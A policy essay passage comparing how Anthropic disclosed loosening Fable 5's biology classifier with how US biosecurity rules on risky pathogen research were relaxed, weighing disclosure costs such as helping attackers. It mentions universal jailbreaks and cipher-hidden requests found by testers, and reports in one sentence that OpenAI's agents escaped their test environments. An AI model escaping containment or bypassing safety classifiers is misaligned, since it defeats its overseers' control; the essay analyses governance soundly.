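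Anthropic also published a draft scale for rating reports, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how far a method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The company can raise the resulting level if it seems to understate the danger, but can't lower it. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed a report of the most severe kind.

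A method that gives an attacker nothing new scores 0, regardless of the other criteria. According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so the finding that took Fable 5 offline might have scored 0. The public or the government may still think a finding is important when the developer rates it low. The same hole in a safeguard will also score lower as competing models improve, even though it still lets through requests the developer meant to block.

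The draft is weaker on duties to people outside the company. It sets no deadline for replying to a researcher or for publishing what Anthropic learned, and it applies only to cybersecurity. The August biology announcement invited general feedback but offered no comparable channel for someone who found a flaw in the new filter. There is also no coordination centre of the kind Longpre and colleagues wanted. The closest equivalent may be a US government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, created under a June 2026 executive order. Anthropic has promised to take part in it.

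In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous biology and chemistry questions with a single universal jailbreak. It chose the participants from applicants and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. This arrangement gets the findings to OpenAI and keeps the methods away from attackers, but the public learns the results only if OpenAI publishes them.

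### Objections to a duty to answer

A duty to answer outside reports can be limited to those that include certain basic information. A company that had to answer everyone might do little else. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many of them written by AI. The Food and Drug Administration receives more than a million reports a year, and a usable one has to identify a patient, a reporter, a suspect drug and a harmful event. An AI developer could similarly require the model, the date, the prompts and the model's answers. Complete reports would get a proper reply, and the rest would get an automatic acknowledgement.

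The public duty is narrower still, since it arises only when a developer announces a change and a finding bears on the reasons for it. For most changes to a filter, probably few or no findings would qualify. Because the developer is the first to judge what is relevant, it could abuse the test by calling inconvenient research irrelevant. If the research is public, the researchers can at least contest that judgement, which is easier if the developer has stated its reasons for the change precisely.

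Another worry is that unverified results would gain authority if companies had to discuss them. CCDH's small sample and the early alarm about rosiglitazone both lend this worry some support. But a company can reply that it could not reproduce a result, that the researchers tested an old version, or that it needs another month, and these replies are useful when they come with evidence. Companies are also best able to check results, because they can run an outsider's prompts on the finished product and on versions the public never sees.

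Publicity is a more serious concern in biology than in most software. A developer that explains exactly why a finding worries it may point attackers to a weakness they had overlooked. It can usually avoid this by describing how the finding affected its decision and leaving out the method, much as Marshall and colleagues reported a gap in several models' refusals without naming the subject. If even the existence of a finding is sensitive, the developer can tell the government or an outside reviewer first and the public once the weakness is fixed. Secrecy helps much less when the finding is already in a leading journal. News agencies around the world had reported on the phages by the time Anthropic announced its update, so attackers would have learned nothing new from a sentence about them.

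## How does biosecurity disclose a relaxed safeguard, and how does AI compare?

Biosecurity means preventing serious harm from dangerous organisms and the knowledge of how to make them. American biologists and the agencies that fund them have loosened restrictions on risky research several times since the 1970s. They usually published more beforehand than AI developers do when changing a filter, and gave outsiders more chance to object. But they could be just as secretive about the individual experiments they allowed afterwards.

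### Recombinant DNA in the 1970s

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, called recombinant DNA, and to grow it inside bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying a toxin gene or a cancer virus could escape and infect people. Researchers voluntarily paused the riskiest experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on precautions, though nobody there could measure the danger. Donald Fredrickson's history, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), opens with a recollection of the conference that describes the benefits and hazards as "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance".

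Fredrickson became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, later that year. In June 1976, after a public hearing, NIH issued guidelines that banned some experiments and set containment levels for most others. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that at the hearing, the scientist Roy Curtiss warned that people might think the researchers drafting the rules had a stake in them. Other speakers wanted more public representation or worried that privately funded research would escape the rules. NIH still adopted roughly what its scientific experts had recommended.

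By 1978, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the guidelines had proved unnecessarily restrictive and lacked a procedure for changing them. NIH loosened them publicly, in stages. It published initial proposals in September 1977 and held a hearing on them in December. It published a new draft for comment in July 1978 and held another hearing in September. The final version came out in December 1978, almost five months after the draft, along with a long explanation of why Fredrickson had accepted or rejected each of the main comments.

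Fredrickson made the decision, but Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, had to approve it. In response to the complaints about representation, Califano expanded the national advisory committee to 25 members, some of them from outside science. He also required at least a fifth of the members of each local biosafety committee, which approves experiments at its own institution, to have no other connection with that institution. NIH had already opened the national committee's meetings to the public and begun publishing its records, partly to avoid charges of secrecy, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

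The evidence was harder to defend than the procedure. In June 1977 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss whether *E. coli* K-12, the weakened strain of gut bacteria that most researchers used, could cause an epidemic. Their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to Fredrickson that they unanimously thought it could not. Supporters of looser rules cited his letter widely, but the full proceedings did not appear until almost a year later. Some participants objected that the letter left out their remaining doubts. The participants had not agreed on whether K-12 might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria.

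For most of a year, outsiders had a reassuring summary that they could not check. Readers of Anthropic's one-sentence account of how it tested Fable 5's new biology classifier are in the same position, except that no proceedings have followed.

NIH scientists also ran an experiment meant to test the worst case. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The live bacteria did not infect the mice, which NIH found reassuring. Critics pointed out that some other preparations of the recombined DNA had infected mice. The full results appeared in 1979, after the looser guidelines had taken effect.

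Some of the groundwork also took place out of public view. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how NIH and EMBO, a European organisation of molecular biologists, coordinated their efforts to relax the American rules. In 1978 *Nature* reported that NIH was trying to "mislead" Europeans about the coming revision. The history treats this report as wrong, and the European Science Foundation published a complaint about it. The revised guidelines adopted most of the recommendations from a joint meeting at Ascot, in England, and suggested moving the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions.

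The historian Susan Wright traces how these controls were introduced and then relaxed in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016). She argues that science alone doesn't explain the changes, because much was still uncertain when NIH relaxed the rules and commercial interest in genetic engineering was growing quickly. NIH kept revising the guidelines about every three months, and had removed most of the controls by the early 1980s. Wright could dispute the reasons decades later because NIH had left a public record of each version, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could write such a history of the rules behind Fable 5's filter.

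NIH kept using the procedure after the controversy, and it sometimes changed the outcome. In July 1996, NIH proposed abolishing its recombinant-DNA advisory committee. That November, after many people objected, NIH (1996) published a revised plan that kept the committee but reduced its size and power. When NIH proposed in 2018 to drop its registration and reporting requirements for gene therapy trials, it gave the public 60 days to comment.

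### The bird-flu pause

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison and Tokyo made versions of it that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

Both teams had already submitted their papers to journals when the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review them. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the main findings without the details needed to repeat the work, and sharing the full methods privately with qualified scientists and health officials. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, and export controls and freedom-of-information law made it hard to build one.

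In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research to allow debate about it. A World Health Organization meeting the next month, attended mainly by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board read revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The new drafts explained the benefits better and made clear that the ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died of it. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

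In a letter that became public, board member Michael Osterholm complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to favour publication. Outsiders could compare his account with the board's published reasons and the split vote. When an AI company consults unnamed experts about a filter, the public cannot tell whether any of them disagreed.

The pause lasted a year instead of 60 days. On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers announced in *Science* and *Nature* that it was over. They argued that they had used the time to explain the work's benefits and their precautions, and that governments had been able to review their rules. Scientists in the United States or with American funding were to wait until the US government set its conditions. NIH had discussed draft conditions at an international public meeting in December, and the government published the final ones in February.

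The researchers who wanted to resume the experiments therefore decided when to do so, at least in countries whose governments did not object. No independent body had to agree, and the researchers had no formal procedure for answering critics. One critic, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, argued that the dangers were as real as before and that nobody had properly weighed them against the benefits. This is the biosecurity case that most resembles a developer loosening its own filter, but the flu researchers signed their decision individually and stated where it did not apply.

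### The gain-of-function funding pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Most of it is uncontroversial, such as making bacteria produce insulin. The dispute is about experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

In the summer of 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mishandled anthrax, the agency disclosed that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. That October the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked scientists to pause current work. The pause initially affected about twenty projects, and NIH later let roughly half of them continue.

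The government also described how it would decide what to do next. NIH commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to analyse the risks and benefits, and the firm's report ran to more than 1,000 pages. The National Academies held two public meetings. The biosecurity advisory board published drafts, took comments and issued its final recommendations in May 2016. The board concluded that existing rules were adequate for most gain-of-function research, but that a small part needed extra review before it was funded.

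This work did not settle how dangerous the experiments were. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby had estimated that each year of such flu research in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier factored in his own laboratory's precautions and estimated less than once in 33 billion years, a difference of more than a millionfold. Gryphon mostly compared altered strains with natural ones, because data on laboratory accidents were too poor to support absolute figures.

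In January 2017 the White House published guidance for the extra review and said an agency could lift the pause once it had adopted a suitable system. The Department of Health and Human Services published its system on 19 December 2017, and NIH director Francis Collins announced the end of the pause the same day. The public could comment on the board's recommendations, but not on the department's final version of them. Lipsitch objected that experiments of this kind had done almost nothing to prepare the world for pandemics while risking an accidental one. The government's main answer to such critics was the new review, which would examine the riskiest proposals individually before NIH funded them.

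### Approvals behind closed doors

NIH staff decided which proposals to send to a review committee in the health department. The department did not publish the names of the committee's members or its assessments, or announce when the committee approved an experiment. In February 2019 *Science* reported that the committee had cleared bird-flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier, the researchers whose papers had started the controversy. Officials explained that grant proposals contain confidential information that could help competitors. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied in the *Washington Post* that the public should be able to read why the government thought the benefits justified the risk.

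The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system in January 2023. A proposal needed review if researchers could "reasonably" anticipate that the experiment would create a more dangerous pathogen. The auditors criticised the department for not defining that standard, which meant different officials could send different kinds of research to the committee. They also recommended that the department share more non-sensitive information about how the committee worked, including its members' expertise.

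Three years of published analysis led to a committee whose decisions the public learned of from a journalist. AI developers similarly disclose more about their written frameworks than about their decisions on particular filters.

### The rules since 2025

President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 tightened the rules again. Two days later NIH began to carry it out. According to a notice reproduced by the University of Maine, NIH would end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was in place. The order allowed 120 days to write that policy, but the government finished it more than ten months late.

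The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that is likely to have any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or immunity, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Experiments that only might have such an outcome can still receive funding, but a single government-wide body must first review them and make a recommendation. NIH announced the policy to researchers on 28 July in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

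The policy partly addresses the auditors' criticisms. The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations. It must also "provide" its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, though the policy does not specify to whom. The policy defines a potentially dangerous experiment as one in which experts would expect the bad outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Because the report is annual and may leave out anything that could compromise security or reveal business secrets, the public may still learn about an approved experiment many months late and in little detail.

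Scientists must attest in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of those declared outside it. AI developers face no equivalent check when they decide a change is too minor to report. A research institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years.

The reception was mixed even among people who had wanted stricter rules. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, told a reporter that the policy could fall anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy's purpose was to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supported strong oversight but warned that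 the banned categories were broad enough to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

Martonicz (2026) reported in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* that critics also asked who would choose the review body's members. The policy calls the body "independent", but the agencies that fund the research set it up and make the final funding decisions.

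The rules have paused some research that seems far from the danger they address. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects had been paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some work on antibodies had also stopped. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* confirms that flagged projects stay paused until the agency issues its own requirements. Like Fable 5's original filter, the rule stops a good deal of harmless work while officials develop a more precise one.

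The policy treats AI more lightly. It prohibits using a computer to design a new organism only if a country or institution of concern takes part, but the rules apply once a researcher proposes to build the design. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor developments in AI and biology. A developer that loosens a biology filter would therefore have no duties under the policy, even if the model then helped someone design an experiment that the government refuses to fund.

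### A published draft of looser laboratory rules

Biosafety, the prevention of accidents, has its own rules, and the government is now loosening and tightening them at the same time. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the recombinant-DNA guidelines with a policy covering all research with biological hazards. After six regional listening sessions, NIH published the full draft on 19 August and took comments until 19 October. It proposed that the final version take effect six months after publication.

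NIH (2026) also published a table that compares the most important current requirements with their proposed replacements. The examples below use two scales. Risk groups classify organisms from 1, for those that do not make healthy adults ill, to 4, for the most dangerous. Biosafety levels classify containment from 1, the least strict, to 4, the strictest.

| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule | Direction |
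|---|---|---|---|
| Using weaker containment than normal | NIH must approve | The local committee approves for risk group 2; NIH must approve first requests for groups 3 and 4 | Looser |
| Low-risk experiments | The whole committee reviews them | One member or a few may approve some kinds | Looser |
| Genetically modified plants | Some experiments need approval or notification | Not covered | Looser |
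| Exposures at biosafety level 2 | NIH must hear of overt exposures immediately | NIH need hear only if someone needs treatment for that particular agent, or in other more serious cases | Looser |
| Public access to incident reports | On request, under freedom-of-information law | Institutions must post all of them online | Stricter |

This table shows which protections NIH wants to weaken, so anyone can object before it does so. NIH would hear about fewer minor accidents, but the public could read about more of them. In August, Anthropic could have published a similar table of its old and new classifier rules, leaving out the examples that would help an attacker.

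Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post the minutes of their biosafety committee meetings online. Previously, people had to ask for them. The minutes show which projects a committee discussed and what containment it required, though institutions may remove sensitive details. The minutes vary in quality, and NIH's draft would make every committee use the same template. The nearest AI equivalent would be a published record of the meeting at which staff approved a looser filter, including the evidence they saw and any objections they raised.

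### How the two fields compare

The table separates changes to biosecurity rules from approvals of single experiments because the government handled the two so differently. The table's example for AI is Anthropic's August update to Fable 5, which is the best-documented recent loosening of a biology filter.

| | Changes to US research rules | Approvals of risky experiments, 2017 system | Fable 5's biology filter, August 2026 |
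|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the change | Drafts or recommendations, months ahead | None to the public | A general promise two months earlier, without a date or draft |
| Published evidence | Records of risk meetings (1978); an analysis of over 1,000 pages (2016) | None at the time of approval | The cut in fallbacks, but no catch rate |
| Public comment | Hearings and written comments | None | Unnamed experts beforehand; general feedback afterwards |
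| Named decision-maker | The director of NIH or a cabinet department | The department, but not its reviewers | The company only |
| Incident reports | Significant accidents to NIH within 30 days or sooner; public on request | Same laboratory duties | Some serious incidents to officials; public reports mostly voluntary |
| Withheld detail | Little in the rules themselves | Reviewers' names and assessments | Classifier rules, test results and experts' names |

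Anthropic told the public about its change on the day it happened, which is better than the health department did with the bird-flu experiments. In most other ways, its August announcement looks more like one of the department's confidential approvals than a change to NIH's rules. But Anthropic's change had the effect of a rule change, because new classifier rules determine what every user can ask the model, whereas an approval lets one team do one experiment.

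AI developers also voluntarily publish some things that biologists often do not. The physician Céline Gounder points out in *Anthropic report* (2026) that no American law required Anthropic to build its biology classifier or to publish the misuse cases it found. Thomas Inglesby, who had criticised the government's secrecy about bird flu, credited Anthropic for doing both, but thought it more serious that the government does not require these models to be assessed for national security risks. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a warning from researchers at six universities that developers of specialised biological models often release them without basic safety assessments. The researchers argued that other life scientists would not tolerate this.

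### Where the comparison breaks down

NIH can demand openness because it pays for the research. Its guidelines were never a general law, and in the 1970s most companies followed them voluntarily. The 2026 policy still largely leaves out private research. Institutions without federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and the government has left broader controls to a working group and possible new laws. Institutions that do receive federal money must report their privately funded gain-of-function work every year, but the government treats the reports as business secrets where appropriate.

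Anthropic may therefore be more fairly compared with a private laboratory than with a university that has an NIH grant. A company that used its own money to make a flu virus more transmissible might have to register the virus with the government, but the funding rules would not require it to hold a hearing or publish a risk analysis. AI developers are unusually open by that standard, but the standard is low, and both supporters and critics of pathogen research have long seen private work as a gap in oversight.

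The two fields also differ in pace. The 2017 committee reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years, while a developer can adjust a classifier several times a month. The new federal review body has 90 days to consider each proposal. A developer that waited that long over every correction would needlessly leave harmless questions blocked.

NIH solved a milder form of this problem in 1978 by sorting changes into major and minor ones. It had to publish a proposed major change at least 30 days before its advisory committee met, and then publish the decision with a response to the comments. Minor changes could go through more quickly. Anthropic announced four changes to the filters on its Fable models between July and November 2026, only about twice the rate at which NIH changed its guidelines around 1980. Anthropic could have given 30 days' notice before opening a new subject,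 especially since it spent several weeks rewriting the August rules. It could record small threshold adjustments in a log.

How often a filter misses requests is also far easier to measure than a laboratory's chance of starting a pandemic. Lipsitch's and Fouchier's estimates could differ by a factor of more than a million because nobody can run a risky laboratory thousands of times and count the pandemics. A developer can test whether a new filter misses more requests than the old one, though it cannot measure how likely a missed request is to lead to an attack. AI developers therefore have less excuse than the biologists did for offering reassurance without figures.

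AI developers can also reverse a mistake more easily. Anthropic could restore Fable 5's old classifier within hours, whereas nobody can recall an escaped virus or a published method. That is a reason to ask for less caution before a change, provided the developer is watching closely enough to notice a mistake. Restoring the classifier would not undo the answers the model had already given.

### Rasmussen's viruses

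The virologist Angela Rasmussen thinks the comparison makes AI companies look better than they are. Her satirical essay of October 2026, *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, retells the industry's recent accidents as if virology laboratories had caused them. "Lab 1", recognisably OpenAI, leaks a virus that infects a competing laboratory, and later leaks others that spread to Europe and the Australian government. "Lab 2", modelled on Anthropic, boasts that it has engineered viruses so dangerous that only a few other powerful laboratories may know about them. Between the episodes, an imagined member of the public grows increasingly alarmed that the laboratories regulate themselves.

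The satire exposes a double standard. AI companies and their supporters often cite dangerous biology as a reason for caution, yet if virologists had announced thousands of containment failures and kept working, governments would probably have closed their laboratories. The 2014 funding pause followed only a few accidents, none of which is known to have made anyone ill. Rasmussen writes that real virologists work under institutional, local and federal rules and "do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks".

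That last claim is the most open to challenge. Two months earlier, Joe Borelli, a former New York City politician, had drawn the opposite lesson in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), arguing that the government had funded gain-of-function research "without adequate safeguards" and should not repeat the mistake with AI. He treats it as settled that such research caused the COVID-19 pandemic, which scientists still dispute, so his article is weak evidence about virology. But his main proposal, compulsory reporting of AI incidents, does not depend on how the pandemic began, and Rasmussen's own story supports it.

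The record of laboratory accidents is a better reply to her. The journalist Alison Young, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed about her book on the subject, has spent more than 15 years uncovering safety breaches at prestigious American laboratories. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* calls such accidents a "persistent and well-documented" source of harm, though it adds that these frequent accidents are usually minor. Regulation has not stopped virologists from making mistakes, and it did not ensure that the public knew what they were doing, as the unannounced bird-flu approvals showed.

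In *Reply to Ebright et al* (2024), Rasmussen and Gronvall had already defended their field in a dispute over government oversight, so she is a participant in the argument as well as an expert on it. Her comparison also concerns accidents more than deliberate changes. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, while Anthropic chose to let Fable 5 answer more questions about biology, and a company could be careful about one and not the other.

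Her point is strongest for what happens after something goes wrong. Under the 2026 policy, a federally funded scientist whose experiment may have made a pathogen more dangerous must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. California gives AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and a filter that turns out weaker than intended may not count as such an incident.

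## What are the costs of disclosing more?

Disclosing more about a loosened safeguard can help attackers, give developers a reason not to test their filters, make important changes hard to find among trivial ones, and embarrass the most candid companies. How serious these problems are depends on what a developer discloses and to whom. For example, the date of a change is almost harmless, but a list of questions that get past a biology filter could be dangerous.

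### Helping attackers

An attacker gets a limited number of attempts before a developer bans the account, so knowing which subjects or phrasings get through is useful. Attackers who learn that a filter has weakened also know when to try. The public can do little with the same information, because only the developer can repair the filter and nobody can quickly make people immune to a new pathogen.

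Computer security addressed the same worry with coordinated disclosure. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2020 paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, that this policy may not suit AI research. They wrote that publication helps attackers who lacked the knowledge and can use it, and helps defenders if they can find a working solution and get it to everyone at risk. Software defenders often can, because a patch may remove a flaw completely. But many harms from AI exploit weaknesses in people and institutions, such as the tendency to believe a convincing fake video, which are much harder to fix.

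A faulty filter falls somewhere between the two. The developer runs it on its own servers, so a repair reaches every user at once, whereas people often put off installing software updates. But the repair may be incomplete. Outsiders also can't repair the filter, so publishing a working way to bypass it informs many potential attackers and very few people who can fix it.

That is a good reason to show the details to skilled testers first. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found universal jailbreaks and ways to hide requests in ciphers, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

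Publicity can still speed up repairs by putting pressure on the company. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues found that once a flaw became public, the chance that the software's maker would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. But an earlier study by Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang found that when a maker patched a flaw nobody had known about, attacks on it spiked before declining. A patch can show attackers where the flaw was before many users have installed it. That problem is smaller for a hosted filter, because the old version disappears when the developer replaces it.

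Customers can press a company to fix a filter without knowing how to bypass it, so a developer can keep much of the benefit of disclosure while withholding the most dangerous details.

| Disclosure | What an attacker gains | Who could safely receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The existence and date of a change | Almost nothing, since users soon notice | Everyone |
| The reasons for it | Little, unless the reason is a specific weakness | Everyone, with the weakness left out |
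| Overall catch rates, old and new | A rough idea of how many attempts to expect | Everyone, as a range if necessary |
| The text of the rules | Help with disguising a request as an allowed one | A regulator or evaluator; worked examples for everyone |
| Known gaps | A subject or method that works | Only people who can fix the gap or check the repair |

Disclosing a filter's known gaps can help an attacker much more than disclosing its catch rate. If a filter stops 95% of harmful requests and attempts are independent, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average to get one through, and knowing the 95% figure does not reduce that number. But on one subject, which Marshall and colleagues left unnamed, some models with a refusal rate of about 95% answered up to 83% of risky prompts. At that rate, an attacker asking about that subject would need between one and two attempts on average.

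It is harder to decide whether to disclose the text of a classifier's rules. Publishing the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier would help honest users understand why it blocks them, but would also help someone pass off a laboratory question as a clinical one. Typical examples from each category would give honest users most of the information they need without revealing exactly where the boundary lies.

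A large fall in the catch rate is the most awkward figure to publish, because attackers would learn that more harmful requests now get through. But if a developer believes it is unsafe to tell the public that its new filter catches 80% of harmful requests instead of 99%, it has a strong reason not to release that filter.

### Discouraging developers from looking

A company that must publish bad results can avoid doing so by not running the test. Charnock and colleagues, writing about models that developers use internally, warn that pressure to disclose could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. A developer could likewise count the harmless questions its new filter no longer blocks and never measure how many harmful ones it misses.

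The good-faith exemption in California's SB 53 may add to the temptation not to test. A company that never compared its old and new filters can more easily claim it believed they were equally strong, but a company whose tests showed the new filters were weaker can't claim that in good faith.

There is evidence of this behaviour in cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with more than 60 people who deal with data breaches. It found that lawyers often tell breach investigators not to write down their findings or recommendations, because a court might order the company to give them to people suing it. The company then has less to learn from. Fear of lawsuits is not quite the same as a duty to publish, but in both cases a written finding can hurt the company that commissioned it.

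The obvious remedy is to require developers to run the tests as well as publish the results. If every notice has spaces for the catch rate and the number of harmful test requests, a developer that did not test has to leave them blank, and readers can see the omission. This works less well for problems nobody has thought to put on the form. A developer could run the standard test and avoid a harder one that it expects to fail.

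Confidentiality can help with some of these costs. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep some findings private, which may make developers more willing to share information. Similarly, since 1976 American pilots have reported their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which publishes the reports without names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. There are so few frontier AI developers that readers could often guess which company a report was about, so a regulator could promise leniency more credibly than anonymity.

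Disclosure duties do not always discourage developers from looking for problems. Anthropic's safety policy already required it to publish Risk Reports at the time it searched its contractors' old conversations and disclosed the gap in its classifiers. But this is only one case, and Anthropic had chosen the duty for itself. A developer that decided not to look would leave no comparable evidence.

### Burying readers in notices

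Developers adjust their systems often. If nine developers each changed a safeguard three times a month and announced every change, they would publish 324 notices a year, most of them about trivial corrections. A reader who has skipped fifty of these will probably skip the one about a model that now answers virology questions. A developer could also hide an unwelcome change among the trivial notices without breaking any rule.

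When warnings are too common, people get used to dismissing them, as has happened in hospitals. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts on their prescribing systems. Doctors got into the habit because they were right to override many of those alerts.

Financial regulators faced a milder version of this problem after December 2023, when American listed companies had to start disclosing material cyberattacks promptly. Some companies used the new section of the disclosure form for attacks they had not judged material. In May 2024 an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked them to report those attacks in a different section, so that investors could tell which attacks were serious.

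AI developers could separate their notices too. Charnock and colleagues propose a report on internal models whenever their use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. They also discuss a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that developers update their reports when a change invalidates their published safety case, and write more when the risk has risen more. A quarterly report on a system that has barely changed could then be very short.

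For filters, a developer could give immediate notice when it opens a new subject, exempts a new group of users or measures a meaningful fall in the catch rate. It could log all other changes and summarise them every quarter. The log would be useful even if few people read it, because testers could set their software to rerun a test whenever an entry appeared. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine developers publish changes in a form that software can follow.

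A disclosure threshold has to be measured from the last full report, or small losses will add up. If each change were compared only with the one before it, a threshold of one percentage point could let six half-point drops take the catch rate from 99% to 96%, quadrupling the misses, without a single notice.

Thresholds also rely on the developer to monitor itself. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that frequent triggers could strain a company's staff and tempt the company to rush its reports. They expect most of the expense to come from setting up the process, since developers already produce much of the material for system cards. When a developer loosens a filter, the main extra work is maintaining a good set of test questions and running the old and new filters on it, which a careful developer would do anyway.

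### Punishing the candid

A company that reports a fault gets press coverage that a competitor with the same unreported fault avoids. Anthropic's classifier gap became a news story because the company disclosed it. Reporters could not have written that story about a company that had never checked for a gap. If customers and regulators punish only the faults they hear about, honest developers lose business to secretive ones, and other developers learn not to disclose.

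Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal found in a 2007 study that a software maker's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a vulnerability in its products. For a company worth $100 billion, that is a loss of about $600 million in market value. The fall was greater when the maker had no patch ready, so a company can expect a smaller fall if it announces a flaw and its fix together.

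Some evidence from hospitals suggests that an organization can admit faults without ruinous consequences, at least when it tells the injured person directly and gives them something in return. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that lawsuits then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study could not separate the effect of honesty from that of the payments, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time. An AI company also has no relationship with the people a weak biology filter puts at risk, so it cannot expect similar goodwill from them.

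Requiring every company to disclose would remove much of the penalty for doing so, because a company's bad figures would appear beside everyone else's. Independent testing also gives companies less to gain from staying silent. SecureBio published the fall in refusals by GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.7 alongside its results for Anthropic's models, so companies could not hide a poor score by not disclosing it.

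Published figures might also lower standards. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers could point to a competitor's weaker practices to argue that their own are good enough. OpenAI's rival-release clause already allows a version of this argument. But without published figures, a company can make the same argument from rumour, and outsiders cannot check whether the rival's safeguards are weaker.

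### Full detail for a few, a summary for everyone

Developers can reduce all four costs by giving the public a summary and showing the full evidence to a regulator or an outside evaluator. Charnock and colleagues recommend this for internal models, and SB 53 already lets companies redact what they publish if they explain the redactions. Sharing details selectively is easier for a developer than it was for the officials who tried it with the bird-flu papers, because a developer needs only a few recipients and can sign an agreement with each.

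A public summary can give a different impression from the evidence behind it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version stated that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but readers learned about the uncertainty only because an outsider had seen both versions.

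In May, METR showed that an outside reviewer who sees non-public material can still be critical. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about the dangers of automating AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. It expected Anthropic to change the public report in response, but did not judge whether Anthropic had been right to leave non-public evidence out of that report.

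### METR at Anthropic

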